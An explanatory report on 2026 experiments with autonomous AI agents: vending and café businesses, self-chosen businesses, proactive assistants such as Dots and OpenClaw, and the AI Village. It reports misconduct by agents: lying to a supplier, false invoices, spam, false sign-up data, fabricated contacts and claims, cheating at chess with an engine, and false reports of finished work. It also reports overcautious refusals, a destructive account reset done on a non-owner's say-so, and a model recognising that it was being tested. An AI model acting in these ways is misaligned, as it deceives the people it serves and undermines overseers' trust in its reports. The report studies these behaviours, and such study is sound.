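An agent can't get a respectable score just by avoiding mistakes, because it has to pay a fee of $2 a day for the machine. An agent that does nothing uses up its starting $500 after 250 days, and the simulation ends early if it then misses the fee for more than ten days in a row.

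Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives these averages from September:

| Developer | Model | Balance after one simulated year |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | $10,537 |

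Newer models can do much better at this. Grok 4.3 had finished with $35, and GPT-6 Sol made 50% more than GPT-5.6 Sol. But Opus 5.5 earned less than the older Opus 5, so general progress does not always make a model better at running a shop. The best models kept using their tools at a steady rate all year and found good prices by bargaining or looking for other suppliers.

The best score is about a quarter of what a good human strategy might earn, which Andon Labs puts at roughly $63,000 a year in an estimate cited by Epoch AI. Nobody appears to have reached that figure by playing the simulation for a year, so it is a rough ceiling and not a measured human score. The agents' balances leave out the cost of running them, which is $810 for a year with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. Subtracting these costs cuts the difference between the two from about $1,100 to less than $400.

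#### When the agent recognizes the test

Claude Fable 5.2, released after those September results, ranked only 12th. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, the model recognized that it was being tested and recalled details of the Vending-Bench paper, such as how the simulation models demand. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a possible trap and customers' complaints as possible exam questions. It placed small orders, missed the wholesale discounts and bargained weakly.

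Fable 5.2's suspicions were partly right, since the simulation does contain dishonest suppliers. But its low rank may reflect how it behaves when it thinks someone is testing it more than how well it can run a business. Tests in real shops partly avoid this problem, but they are slower and their results are much harder to compare.

### A shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm

By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven real vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with total sales of more than $14,000 (Andon Labs, *Safety Report August 2025*, 2025). In 2026 it moved on to businesses with human employees. Fortune (2026) describes a lead agent that acts as chief executive and agents under it that handle purchasing, logistics and messages to customers.

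An agent called Luna manages Andon Market, a store in San Francisco. In August, Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had written an attendance policy but forgot about it and needed a reminder before acting. The store was losing money in September, though Schäfer, in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*, found that its employees were satisfied.

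#### What Mona decided

The Stockholm café opened in mid-April under Mona, an agent that runs on Google's Gemini. Oman Observer reports that Mona received the lease, some starting capital and instructions to run the café profitably, be friendly and figure out the operational details alone. It applied for permits, wrote the menu and found suppliers. It also worked out that the café needed people to make the coffee, so it advertised for staff, interviewed candidates by phone and hired two people.

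Mona was much worse at keeping the café supplied. It ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until the staff explained that they would probably explode. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account of this and of an order for 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. The baristas put the oddest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame". Willison also objects to the burden that experiments like this put on outsiders.

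Mona also bought 3,000 rubber gloves, and on some days ordered bread too late for the baristas to make sandwiches. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blames the context window. She says that once an old order drops out of it, Mona "completely forgets what she has ordered in the past" (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*). That could explain repeated or missing orders, but the problem with the eggs was more likely that Mona lacked context about the kitchen, which any barista could have supplied.

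Running the café makes different demands on an agent than setting it up. Getting a permit is close to a bounded task, because it ends once an official grants or refuses the permit. Ordering bread continues for as long as the café stays open, and each day the agent has to remember yesterday's order, notice what went to waste and adjust.

#### What people still did

Fortune describes the agents as running businesses without a human decision-maker. That seems mostly right for daily management, but people had already made some of the biggest decisions. Andon Labs chose to open a café in Stockholm, provided the money, and is the staff's formal employer. Human baristas make and serve everything, and they catch mistakes that Mona cannot detect.

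By May, the café had taken in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000 of its roughly $21,000 budget, according to AP's *The barista is human* and Landymore. Some of that spending went to one-time setup costs. But the café was still unprofitable in November, when Tuutti (2026) reported in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* that it had fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, the computing needed to run Mona cost at least as much as the café took in.

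Early sales had averaged roughly $200 a day, so ten customers would have to spend $20 each to match them. Novelty probably brought in some of the first visitors. A human manager might also have failed with the same premises and budget, and without a comparable café run by a person, we can't tell how much of the loss Mona caused.

### Businesses that agents chose themselves

Anthropic told Claudius to run a vending machine, and Andon Labs gave Mona a café. Other experiments let the agent choose its business. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (September 2026) describes seven agents, each given $300, a computer and the instruction to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had earned nothing. One agent, running on Qwen 3.8, billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had never done, and Bottleneck Labs immediately voided the invoices. Another collected about 780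 job seekers' email addresses and sent them spam.

Almost all the agents chose to sleep for most of the experiment, and one slept for more than 40 hours in a row. They still had a goal, time and money, but no one was waiting for a reply. Claudius had a steady stream of Slack messages to react to, so its month of activity is weaker evidence of persistence than it first appears.

Starting with an existing business did not help much either. In July, Bottleneck Labs gave GPT-5.6 Sol a working iPhone app and told it to grow the business as much as possible. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* praises the agent's engineering, but after 24 hours the app had grown from 61 users to 66 and earned no new revenue. The agent had spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers.

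Newer models did somewhat better in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, where agents come up with their own business ideas and try to make the most profit. Three models launched five businesses each on November 30, with $1,000 per business. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, gives the results:

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
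| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Fable 5.2 found useful products that strangers would pay for, including energy-code reports for builders and funeral programs delivered the same day, and no person had suggested them. This is an advance on the password generators and temperature converters that agents wrote for themselves in 2025, although 11 sales is a small number. The same model had done poorly in the simulated vending business, so simulated profits may be a bad guide to which agent will find real customers.

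GPT-6.2 Astra came first without selling anything. It spent little on advertising, refused to accept websites' terms of service for its businesses and filed 21 requests for human help. It also turned customers away because it read a rule about delivery within 24 hours too literally. Neon did more of the work without asking for help, but it was no more successful. It entered false birth dates on sign-up forms and promised products it did not yet have.

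### What a profit target supplies

A profit target lets an agent compare very different decisions in the same unit. Fable 5.2's 11 sales brought in about $63 each, and 1.7% of the people who clicked on its advertisements bought something. The average click was therefore worth

$$0.017 \times \$63.45 \approx \$1.08.$$

Its businesses spent about $2.60 per click, counting all their costs except computing. Faisal gives a typical conversion rate of about 4% for businesses run by people. At that rate, each click would have brought in $2.54, nearly enough to break even. An agent can do this calculation while the business is running, without waiting for someone to review its work, and see that it needs to persuade more visitors, find cheaper clicks or charge more.

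The measure works only if the agent uses it, and Claudius kept selling cubes at a loss even though it could see its balance. Profit also responds slowly. Advertising costs money today and may bring in a customer next week, so the most cautious agent did best over 77 hours. A balance also leaves out anything that doesn't cost the business money. In the simulation, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous one had charged those lower amounts. Such a lie raises the score if it succeeds, though GPT-6 Astra earned the most without ever lying.

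An agent without a specified goal has to choose its own measure of success, and it can choose badly. Claudius and Seymour Cash sometimes chatted all night when they had no customers. One morning Anthropic's staff found them celebrating "eternal transcendence", with a list of achievements that included 27 notes about the journey and an "infinite pipeline" of sales.

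## Assistants that start tasks on their own

An agent running a shop can check its decisions against the bank balance. A personal assistant has no single number to go by, but it may have access to a user's email, calendar and purchases, which hold many clues about what the user would like done. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a user who bought a television a few weeks before its price fell by $300. Without having been asked to watch the price, the assistant notices the sale, checks the store's price-match policy and, once the user approves, starts a refund request.

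A language model computes only when a program calls it. The simplest way to make it seem attentive is to call it on a timer, such as every half hour or at seven each morning. Software can also call the model when something happens, such as an email arriving. Neowin's *OpenAI launches autonomous Workspace Agents in ChatGPT* describes agents that can run on a schedule or respond to requests in the messaging app Slack.

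Timers and triggers only determine when the model runs. To find something to do, it also needs a standing list of duties or enough stored knowledge of the user to guess what would help. The list might include checking for urgent email. With stored knowledge, the model can go further and, for example, move a meeting because it has a note that the user picks up a child from school at three.

### One wake-up in OpenClaw

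OpenClaw is open-source software that connects a language model of the user's choice to messaging apps, files, tools and a scheduler. Its developers call the scheduled wake-ups heartbeats, and OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* documents how they work. Suppose that a user has written a file called HEARTBEAT.md with two duties, which are to look for urgent unread email every 30 minutes and to look for meetings that need preparation every two hours. A wake-up then goes like this:

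1. A timer fires, by default every 30 minutes. The software checks that the time falls within any hours the user has set and that the agent isn't busy with other work.
2. The software compares each duty with the time it last ran. Usually only the email check is due, so the calendar check stays out of the prompt. If neither is due, the software skips the wake-up to save the cost of calling the model.
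3. The software sends the model a message in the user's place. The default message tells the model to read HEARTBEAT.md and follow it strictly, and adds: "Do not infer or repeat old tasks from prior chats."
4. The model works in the usual loop of actions and results. It opens the inbox, reads what is new and may reply to a message or run a script if its instructions call for that.
5. If nothing needs attention, the model answers with a fixed all-clear code and the software discards the answer. Otherwise the software sends an alert to whichever messaging app the user has chosen.

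The chat history hides the wake-up messages and the all-clears. After a morning of silent checks, the user sees only a message about an urgent email, which the agent seems to have sent on its own initiative. Small talk can also come from the checklist, since the sample in the documentation includes a light daytime check-in if nothing else is pending. The hidden messages can remain in the underlying transcript, where anyone investigating the agent's behavior could find them.

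The model has the most freedom when HEARTBEAT.md is missing, because the software still calls the model and lets it decide what to do. If the file exists but is empty, the software skips the wake-up.

The cost of tokens limits how much context the agent gets when it wakes. Sending the full conversation history takes about 100,000 tokens each time, or 4.8 million a day at the default interval. Starting each wake-up in a fresh session reduces this to between 2,000 and 5,000 tokens per wake-up. But the agent then no longer has the earlier conversation, in which the user may have mentioned being worried about a deadline.

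Developers also try to stop agents from inventing work. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)*, which documents a similar feature in another agent, describes a "Don't-invent-work guard", an instruction to reply briefly and stop when nothing meaningful has changed. So an agent that stays silent may just be following instructions.

### Agents that could have written their own to-do lists

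HEARTBEAT.md is an ordinary file that the agent can edit. An agent that needs an email account could list the steps there, work through them at successive wake-ups and add new ones when it runs into obstacles, without a person prompting it again.

*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes agents that rarely started tasks on their own. In February 2026 the team ran six OpenClaw agents around the clock, four on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had persistent memory, email, and permission to change any file in their workspace, including their own instructions. Twenty AI researchers interacted with them over two weeks. People initiated most of the agents' actions and provided most of the high-level direction. The agents readily asked for detailed instructions, and one, Ash, did so even after its owner had told it to act autonomously.

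Even with a standing duty, an agent needed a lot of human help. The researchers told it to check its email and respond when appropriate, but it repeatedly answered messages it had already answered. They asked it to devise its own way of keeping track, and eventually restricted it to unread messages. Getting the instruction right took several days. The agent had the goal and a timer, but it lacked the context that people don't want the same reply twice, which a human assistant would hardly need to be told.

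The models may have been capable of more than these results show. The researchers were mainly looking for security failures and did not measure how often agents took the initiative under controlled conditions. OpenClaw's scheduler also failed often until an update on February 10. The agents may have received the default wake-up message, which discouraged them from looking beyond the list. Both models are also older than GPT-6 Astra, which powers OpenAI's assistants.

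Triggers bring a further difficulty, because a new message may contain a request from someone other than the assistant's owner. In another of the tests, a researcher who did not own Ash told it a made-up secret and then pressed Ash to delete the email that mentioned the secret. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so it proposed resetting the account as a "nuclear" option and asked the researcher, rather than its owner, for permission. After the researcher had approved this twice, Ash reset the account and lost access to its mail.

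### Who was behind the posts on Moltbook

Moltbook is a social site, similar to Reddit, that admits only AI agents. According to Shapira and colleagues, 2.6 million agents registered in its first weeks. The posts may not show what agents talk about when people leave them alone, because an owner can tell an agent what to post. The number of registrations isn't evidence of independent activity either, since an agent can register without posting and one person can run many agents.

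When an agent posts a complaint about its owner, the owner might have dictated it word for word or asked for something funny about bad bosses. The owner might also have added "post on Moltbook twice a day" to the checklist and left the subject to the agent, in which case the agent chose to complain but didn't choose to post. Any of these instructions could produce exactly the same text, so the post alone doesn't show which one the owner gave.

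Timing offers some evidence. By default, an OpenClaw wake-up runs every 30 minutes and the software cuts it off after ten. Posts that an agent writes during wake-ups should therefore all fall in the same third of the half-hour cycle, even if an outsider doesn't know when the timer fires. If an agent posted ten times at random moments instead, the probability that all ten would fall within some ten-minute part of the cycle is

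$$10 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^{9} \approx \frac{1}{2{,}000}.$$

A long run of posts in the same part of the cycle would be good evidence that a timer triggered them. Irregular posts would be weaker evidence that a person did, because an email can also wake the agent, the software postpones wake-ups when the agent is busy, and owners can change the interval.

Timing also can't show who had the idea, since an owner could write instructions on Monday that the agent carries out on a timer all week. To find out, an investigator would need the system prompt, the checklist, the memory files and the full transcript. Shapira and colleagues had this kind of access to their own agents and found that people had started most of what the agents did. We can't infer the proportion on Moltbook from six laboratory agents, but the finding is a good reason not to assume that a post was spontaneous just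 because it has an agent's name on it.

### Dots, Muse and persistent mode

Large companies built consumer products from the same components in the second half of 2026. Meta launched Muse on September 8 for people aged 18 and over (ABC News, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, 2026). Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that "proactively helps people meet their goals and suggests ideas." Muse can book, buy and negotiate for its user, and it works on a separate virtual machine for each user (Constantin, *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates*, 2026).

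*Meta is testing human callers behind its Muse AI agent, Reuters reports* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes internal posts showing that contractors had quietly placed some of the phone calls that users made through the agent. A successful call through Muse is therefore poor evidence of what the model can do, unless Meta discloses whether a person or the model made the call.

OpenAI introduced its own assistants, Dots, on September 29. Each Dot has a cloud computer and browser and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to Keverenge's *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (2026). On its Japanese launch page, *dots のご紹介* (2026), OpenAI promises that a Dot will work toward the user's goals 24 hours a day and deliver finished work before the user thinks to ask for it.

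Much of what Dots do still starts with an assignment. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) gives the example of a user who is looking for an apartment and provides a budget and a list of requirements. The Dot then keeps checking the listings without daily prompting. It shows the user what it is monitoring, lets the user remove any task, and needs approval for every purchase. The user still sets the goal in this example, whereas the television refund starts from something the Dot found.

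The persistent mode for OpenAI's Codex would go further. Wired found it in August in the public code for the command-line version. *Nevertheless, OpenAI Persists With New Always-On Agent* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that the agent would apparently keep working until the user put it to sleep. A setting called "Proactivity" would have it create follow-up tasks for itself after finishing the original request. At the time, users were complaining that Codex often stopped before finishing the task they gave it.

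These products and features had reached very different stages:

| Product or feature | Status |
|---|---|
| Muse | Released September 8 |
| Human callers for some Muse requests | In testing in September |
| Dots | Released gradually from September 29 on more expensive plans, tested with some Plus users in November, and released on the $20-a-month Plus plan on December 2 |
| Email addresses for Dots | Announced in December as coming soon |
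| Help from Dots during live meetings | In development in December |
| Persistent mode for Codex | In public code in August, but not yet live |

The code for persistent mode is evidence of what OpenAI was building, not of whether the agent could choose good follow-up tasks.

### When an unrequested task is worth starting

An agent can do any task badly, but when it starts one that nobody requested, it might also do something the user didn't want, even if it does it well.

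OpenAI has been trying to make ChatGPT more proactive since at least September 2025, when it launched Pulse. Axios' *With new app, ChatGPT prompts you* (2025) quotes the company's Fidji Simo on helping people "even when you don't think — or know how — to ask," but cautions that not everyone will want a proactive chatbot. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that, a year later, chief executive Sam Altman said the first release of Dots was limited partly because of the amount of computing they need and partly because OpenAI was still learning how people would use such an assistant.

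Ortiz describes the reception of Dots as generally positive, but users might like them mainly for the tasks users assign. More informative measures would be the share of a Dot's own suggestions that users accept and how often they regret accepting them.

Frequent checking makes it hard for an assistant to be helpful without being annoying, because even a low error rate can make most of its alerts needless. Suppose an assistant checks a user's inbox 48 times a day, and one check finds something the user would want to know, which it always reports. If it also sends a needless alert after 5% of the other 47 checks, the user gets about 2.4 needless alerts a day, or about 70% of all alerts. For most alerts to be useful, the assistant would have to send needless ones after no more than about 2% of the uneventful checks.

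Asking for approval makes a bad guess much less harmful. If the television was a gift and the user would rather not contact the store, they can decline the refund in a few seconds. An agent that acts first can do far more damage. Dellinger mentions an OpenClaw agent that deleted a person's entire inbox overnight. But approval doesn't help with opportunities the agent misses, because the user never sees them. It also provides little protection if the user approves everything without reading it.

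### Goals inferred from a person's data

The television refund is a real case of choosing a task. The Dot has to pick out one purchase from what may be hundreds of receipts and thousands of emails, then connect it to a sale and a store policy. If no one told it to track prices, it has done part of the work that people did in the earlier cases by naming the theorem, the bug or the business.

The Dot picks the task, but it does not have to decide what matters, because the user's standing wishes and data supply the goal and the context. Nearly everyone would like $300 back, and OpenAI designed Dots to look for ways to help. The user's approval is also a check on the plan. On a new account, with no inbox connected and no record of past conversations, the same Dot would not know about the television. It could still suggest that the user compare internet plans, but that is generic advice that requires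 no knowledge of the user.

An agent's inference about what the user wants becomes less reliable as tasks build on one another. Suppose a programmer, before going to bed, asks Codex in persistent mode to fix a login error. Adding a test that would catch the error if it returned is an obvious follow-up, and the programmer would probably welcome it. The agent might next reorganize the login code, then rewrite other parts of the program to match. Each task follows sensibly from the last, but it becomes harder to tell from the original request whether the programmer wants it, and the request doesn't specify when to stop.

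## The AI Village, with assigned goals and with none

The AI Village's organizers give the agents a goal in most weeks and occasionally tell them to pick their own. The same agents, with the same computers and memories, therefore work both with an assigned goal and without one. They have no user whose email and receipts they could use to guess what to do next, as a personal assistant can.

AI Digest, a research initiative that tracks what AI can do, launched the Village in April 2025. The idea came from Daniel Kokotajlo's proposal to let 100 agents each pursue their own goal, as Tekofsky recounts in *Season 1 Recap*. The Village opened with four agents running for two hours each weekday. By 2026 it had 27 agents running for eight hours, according to Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*.

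### How the Village runs

The agents use models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers. Each has a Linux computer, internet access, a Google account and a place in a shared chat. They run in the usual loop of actions and results. According to the FAQ in the organizers' newsletter, AI Village, the actions include clicking a point on the screen, and the model gets a new screenshot after each action. The loop continues as long as the Village is open, so an agent that finishes a task still gets another turn.

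About every 40 actions, the scaffold prompts the agent to write notes on what to remember, then clears its context window. When the notes get too long, it prompts the agent to shorten them. Agents sometimes leave out things they need. For example, an agent might omit that it has a Twitter account and never post there again.

The organizers set a goal by posting a message in the chat, usually on a Monday, and put a reminder in the system prompt. They typically send one to four more messages during the week. In the first months any viewer could also write in the chat, but the organizers closed it to the public in the summer of 2025. People can still email the agents.

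A weak scaffold could make capable models look incapable. To test this, the organizers ran a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5 in a scaffold based on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and noticed no major difference over four months. The comparison was informal and covered only one model, but it suggests that the Village's software isn't the main limit on what the agents can do.

### A fundraiser, a party and an experiment

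The first assigned goal was to choose a charity and raise as much money as possible for it. The agents chose two, Helen Keller International and Malaria Consortium, and raised $1,984 in 38 days, according to AI Digest's timeline. Viewers helped them in the chat throughout.

Next, the organizers asked the agents to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. After 33 days, 23 people came to a park in San Francisco for a performance of the agents' interactive science fiction story. During the project, OpenAI's o3 told the other agents about a list of 93 contacts that did not exist. They treated it as real, and the group lost more than eight hours. In a shared chat, one agent's made-up claim becomes part of every agent's context, and each agent that accepts it probably makes it more credible to the rest.

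In September 2025 the agents had to design, run and write up an experiment with human participants. They chose to study how an AI's personality affects trust and calculated that they needed 126 responses, but they got only 39. They then discovered that they had never set up the different conditions they meant to compare, so even 126 responses would not have answered their question. The organizers also had to step in to stop the agents from misleading participants about payment and ethics approval.

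While working on global poverty and later on a puzzle game, Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails, most to addresses that did not exist. Most of the emails contained invented claims, such as partnerships with charities. The organizers now require the agents to get approval before contacting strangers.

AI Village's review of 2025 describes what the agents achieved after the chat closed as "almost fully autonomous" and counts $200 of merchandise sales among those achievements. But the chat was open for the first half of that project, so viewers may have helped with some of the sales. The 39 participants and the 98 subscribers to one agent's newsletter are better evidence of autonomy. In both cases people set the goal, and the agents worked out how to pursue it.

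Having many agents did not clearly help. When the organizers gave a Village goal to a single agent, it typically did about as well as the whole group.

### Better models and smaller donations

Models from late 2025 were much better at staying on an assigned task. In the spring, o3 regularly abandoned its goals to work on spreadsheets, and Gemini 2.5 Pro spent two weeks acting as if it were trapped, when it was actually clicking in the wrong places. The organizers had not seen GPT-5.2 abandon its goals like this, and Gemini 3 Pro kept going after setbacks. Claude Opus 4.5 played 15 games in a chess tournament, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 played eight. Even the newer agents became less effective once they had done the most obvious tasks.

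The number of games measures speed, not chess skill, and the only checkmates in that tournament came from agents that had secretly consulted a chess program. The Village also has only one copy of each model, with one set of memories. Gemini 2.5 Pro had filled its notes with supposed software faults, so it tended to see its next misclick as another fault. A copy without those notes might have done better. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) surveys tests like this, including the Village, and concludes that such tests can't cleanly rank models, because two runs of the same model may differ more than two models do.

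In April 2026 the organizers repeated the fundraiser with newer models, and the agents raised only $510, from 17 donors. Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, gives several reasons. Viewers had been the main donors in 2025, and fewer people were following this time. The chat was closed, so nobody could join in or help the agents when they got stuck. A fundraiser run by AI was also no longer much of a novelty.

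The agents were partly responsible for this, because they aimed most of their promotion at other AIs. On one small blogging site for agents, Claude Opus had written 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. The agents also made a 29-page campaign site, videos and games. They were by all accounts more capable than their predecessors and could produce far more material, but that did little to help them reach people with money, which the goal required.

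An event in June 2026 had a similar result. The agents organized it in under a week instead of 33 days, but only 15 people came, out of more than 70 who had said they would. The agents had help from an experienced human organizer, Larissa Schiavo, who signed the rental agreement, did the shopping and ran the room. Turnout and donations depend on people's interest as well as the agents' skill, so neither decline shows that the models had become worse.

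### Weeks without an assigned goal

The organizers first gave the agents "holidays" of two days to a week between goals. In late August 2025 they made free choice the goal for a week, and AI Digest's *Pursue whatever you'd like to* describes the results. Similar weeks followed in October, December and February.

| Week | What agents chose | What they finished | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
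| August 2025 | Puzzle games, a newsletter, reports on supposed software faults | Eight articles about AI | General readers |
| October 2025 | Computer art, a news digest, a bot to fetch NASA's picture of the day | Six artworks, charts and the digest, but not the bot | General readers and viewers |
| December 2025 | Dashboards, letters about AI consciousness, a catalog of computer problems | An activity dashboard and an 11,000-word guide to managing memory | Mostly the agents |
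| February 2026 | A Village archive, a handbook, essays, a toolkit for park cleanups | All of these | Mostly the agents and their followers, apart from the toolkit |

In August, o3 spent days searching for a spreadsheet called the "Environment Matrix". When the organizers replied that it had never existed, o3 created a "reconstructed" version for the other agents to fill in from memory. Claude Opus 4.1 declared 13 Sudoku puzzles in a row impossible to solve. Several agents wrote long reports on software bugs that were probably their own mistakes.

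The organizers ruled out some of this in October, when they told agents in the opening message to avoid documents, spreadsheets and bug reports (AI Digest, *Choose your own goal!*, 2025). The projects that week were the most varied of the four. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made art by writing programs that draw patterns, and found a way around an editor that seemed to corrupt longer programs. But by Wednesday Claude Opus 4.1 was writing a policy document and a history of the Village's first 190 days.

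By December the ban had ended and the agents were reporting faults again. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro compiled an "Atlas of Friction" until Adam Binksmith, one of the organizers, told them that nearly all the problems were their own errors (AI Digest's *Each agent* (2025) reproduces the exchange). Gemini 2.5 Pro then called further documentation "a waste of time" and changed course. The agents had used the same computers for months, but they needed a person to point out their mistake. Gemini 2.5 Pro also took two and a half days to receive one file from another agent.

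In January 2026 the organizers had an agent choose the goal. AI Digest's *Elect a village leader. They choose this week’s goal!* reports that the Village elected DeepSeek-V3.2 as its leader. The agents then spent three days repairing an interactive fiction game, and each repair introduced new bugs, but they eventually got it online. Their second project, a knowledge base, ended up on a computer that the other agents could not reach.

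### Four days in February 2026

The February message, which AI Digest's *Pick your own goal* (2026) gives in full, gave the agents context and direction. It announced that Claude Sonnet 3.7 would retire that week after 928 hours in the Village, encouraged the agents to pick something new, and urged them "not to sleep, wait, or monitor". The agents had 16 working hours over four days.

The agents' largest joint project was an event log, a structured list of what had happened in the Village since it opened. About a dozen agents had to add to one file at the same time. They reserved blocks of entry numbers in the chat, downloaded the latest version before adding to it, and announced when they were done. The log grew from 276 entries to 487.

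Many entries had the wrong date. The agents collected more than 100 confirmed dates from old transcripts and found a simple rule that fit them all:

$$\text{date of Day } N = \text{April 2, 2025} + (N - 1) \text{ days}.$$

Day 78, for instance, was June 18. After applying the rule, the agents announced that every date was correct. GPT-5.2 then found 34 events with wrong dates, including discussions dated earlier than the event they were about. The agents corrected those too.

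Nobody had asked for the log or told the agents how to divide the work. This is good evidence that agents can agree on a project, split it up and finish it without a person directing them. It helped that anyone could easily check progress by counting the entries and comparing dates with transcripts.

The details are less certain, because language models write AI Digest's public summaries, which carry a warning about inaccuracies. Two summaries give conflicting counts for the log. In one, it grew from 276 to 413 entries on Thursday and reached 487 on Friday. In the other, it had 93 entries on Thursday night and 276 on Friday morning, though the Village was closed in between. In an earlier summary, Claude Opus 4 made its first 512 tile in the game 2048 several days before its first 128 tile, which is impossible because players build larger tiles out of smaller ones.

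According to both February summaries, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also wrote 52 essays in a single day. But the more detailed account lists 24 on the day the model joined and 28 on the next, which is still about one essay every nine minutes in a four-hour day. The essays had titles like "The Forgetting Problem" and "The Evaluation Gap", and were mostly about the difficulties of groups of agents. In the last one, the model tried to bring together what it called "a series I mostly haven't read".

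Other agents wrote a 46-section handbook on how the Village works and built a searchable timeline, a directory of the Village's websites and a diagram of who had worked with whom. A few projects could help outsiders, including templates for running a park cleanup and a tool for checking calendar files. There is little sign that anyone outside the Village used them that week.

Even the agents did not get the full benefit of their archive. During the April fundraiser, they took a figure of $232 from one agent's donation page and believed it was the previous year's total. On April 10, gemini-3-1-pro (2026) celebrated in *FINAL COUNTDOWN* that they had beaten it with $235. The previous year's real total was more than eight times higher, and Binksmith had to correct them. Either the log did not contain the right figure or nobody looked it up.

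### Work that agents reported and nobody could find

The handbook went online on the Thursday of that February week. Claude Haiku 4.5 had reported uploading Section 46 successfully, but the server had returned an error and the section was missing. Five other agents found the gap when they checked the site in the last nine minutes of Wednesday's session, and Haiku uploaded the section again the next morning.

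Two other agents had a problem that was harder to detect. GitHub, where the agents publish their code, had hidden these two agents' accounts from the public. When GPT-5.2 submitted a change, agents who were logged in could see it, but anyone else got a "not found" page. The agents argued about whether the change existed. Other agents eventually copied the hidden work into their own submissions so people could see it.

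The timeline had another fault. An automatic process updated one copy of the event log, but the website read a different copy, so visitors saw old data while the process seemed to be working. In each case, the agent took evidence that it had done something as evidence that the result had reached its audience. Opening the public page without logging in would have exposed all three problems.

The organizers looked for deliberate deception in 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning from 2025. They found 64 cases where an agent expressed an intention to make something up and then did so, for example by reporting a web address that did not exist. The search could only find cases where the agent had put the intention into words, and many false claims came with no such statement. For example, o3 would fill a gap with plausible placeholder data and later forget that the data was not real.

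Both newer and older models continued to make false reports. In September 2026, DeepSeek-V3.2 claimed credit for seven comments to software maintainers that it had never posted. Its command tool had broken without giving a warning, and it had gone on inventing results. Claude Opus 4.8 discovered this, and DeepSeek lowered its own performance rating from 98.2 to about 30. Other agents now often check such claims, whereas in 2025 the claim about the 93 contacts went unchallenged for hours.

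### Why so many projects were about the Village

According to one of the February summaries, the agents spent two days building their own museum. They continued to make things about themselves. After another free week ending on April 3, they published reflections on their own frameworks and a diagram connecting them. In June, when the organizers asked some of them to surprise each other, they produced portraits of the agents, a quiz on Village history and a poem made entirely from things agents had said. Agents were a natural subject for the June assignment because they were also its audience, but the February message did not limit the audience to agents.

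The most likely explanation is that the agents' context is mostly about the Village. An agent's prompt contains its notes about the Village, recent messages from other agents and its latest actions. Hardly any of it is about people outside the Village who have problems to solve. The organizers also found that agents playing games without a shared chat kept playing whichever game they started with. If agents tend to take the first workable idea, that idea will often be about something already in their context.

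Accumulated memory can't fully explain why the agents write about groups of agents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had no history in the Village when it arrived in February, yet it started writing on that subject immediately, apparently prompted by the chat alone. In a later week, however, the newcomer GLM-5.2 built a site that pairs Chinese proverbs with equivalents from other cultures, and expanded it from 20 entries to more than 800 in a day.

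Work on the Village itself was also easier to finish. In February the agents' email accounts could not reach outsiders, and websites often blocked them or hid their posts. Work on the archive needed no reply from anyone, and the transcripts gave the agents an almost endless list of things to do, which suited their instructions to keep acting and never wait. A person with the same instructions and no way to email outsiders might well have started organizing the files too. The mention of Sonnet 3.7's retirement also drew the agents' attention to the past, and eight of them worked on preserving that model's knowledge and saying goodbye to it.

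The more varied projects in October suggest that a sentence or two from the organizers can change what agents choose. A better test would be to give copies of the same agents either the Village's chat history or a folder of requests from strangers, then tell both groups to pick anything they liked. If the second group worked on the requests, the museum would reflect the agents' surroundings more than their interests.

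### Four months with one goal each

In July 2026 the organizers tried something between the two arrangements, giving each of 22 agents a different goal and letting them continue until November 6. According to AI Digest's summary, Claude Opus 5 was making a daily word game until an organizer named George moved it to mathematics in late July. The agent disproved seven conjectures by that evening and about 480 by the end.

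Many of these were conjectures about graphs, which are networks of points and lines, and a computer program had generated dozens of them. A single network that breaks the claimed rule disproves a conjecture, and other programs can verify it. Opus 5 kept searching for months, skipped conjectures it had already disproved and retracted 15 results that turned out to be wrong. Other agents reran its checks and found further errors by reading its code. Opus 5 had the same abilities in its first weeks, which it spent on word puzzles, but once somebody had picked the field, it needed very little help to produce results that survived checking.

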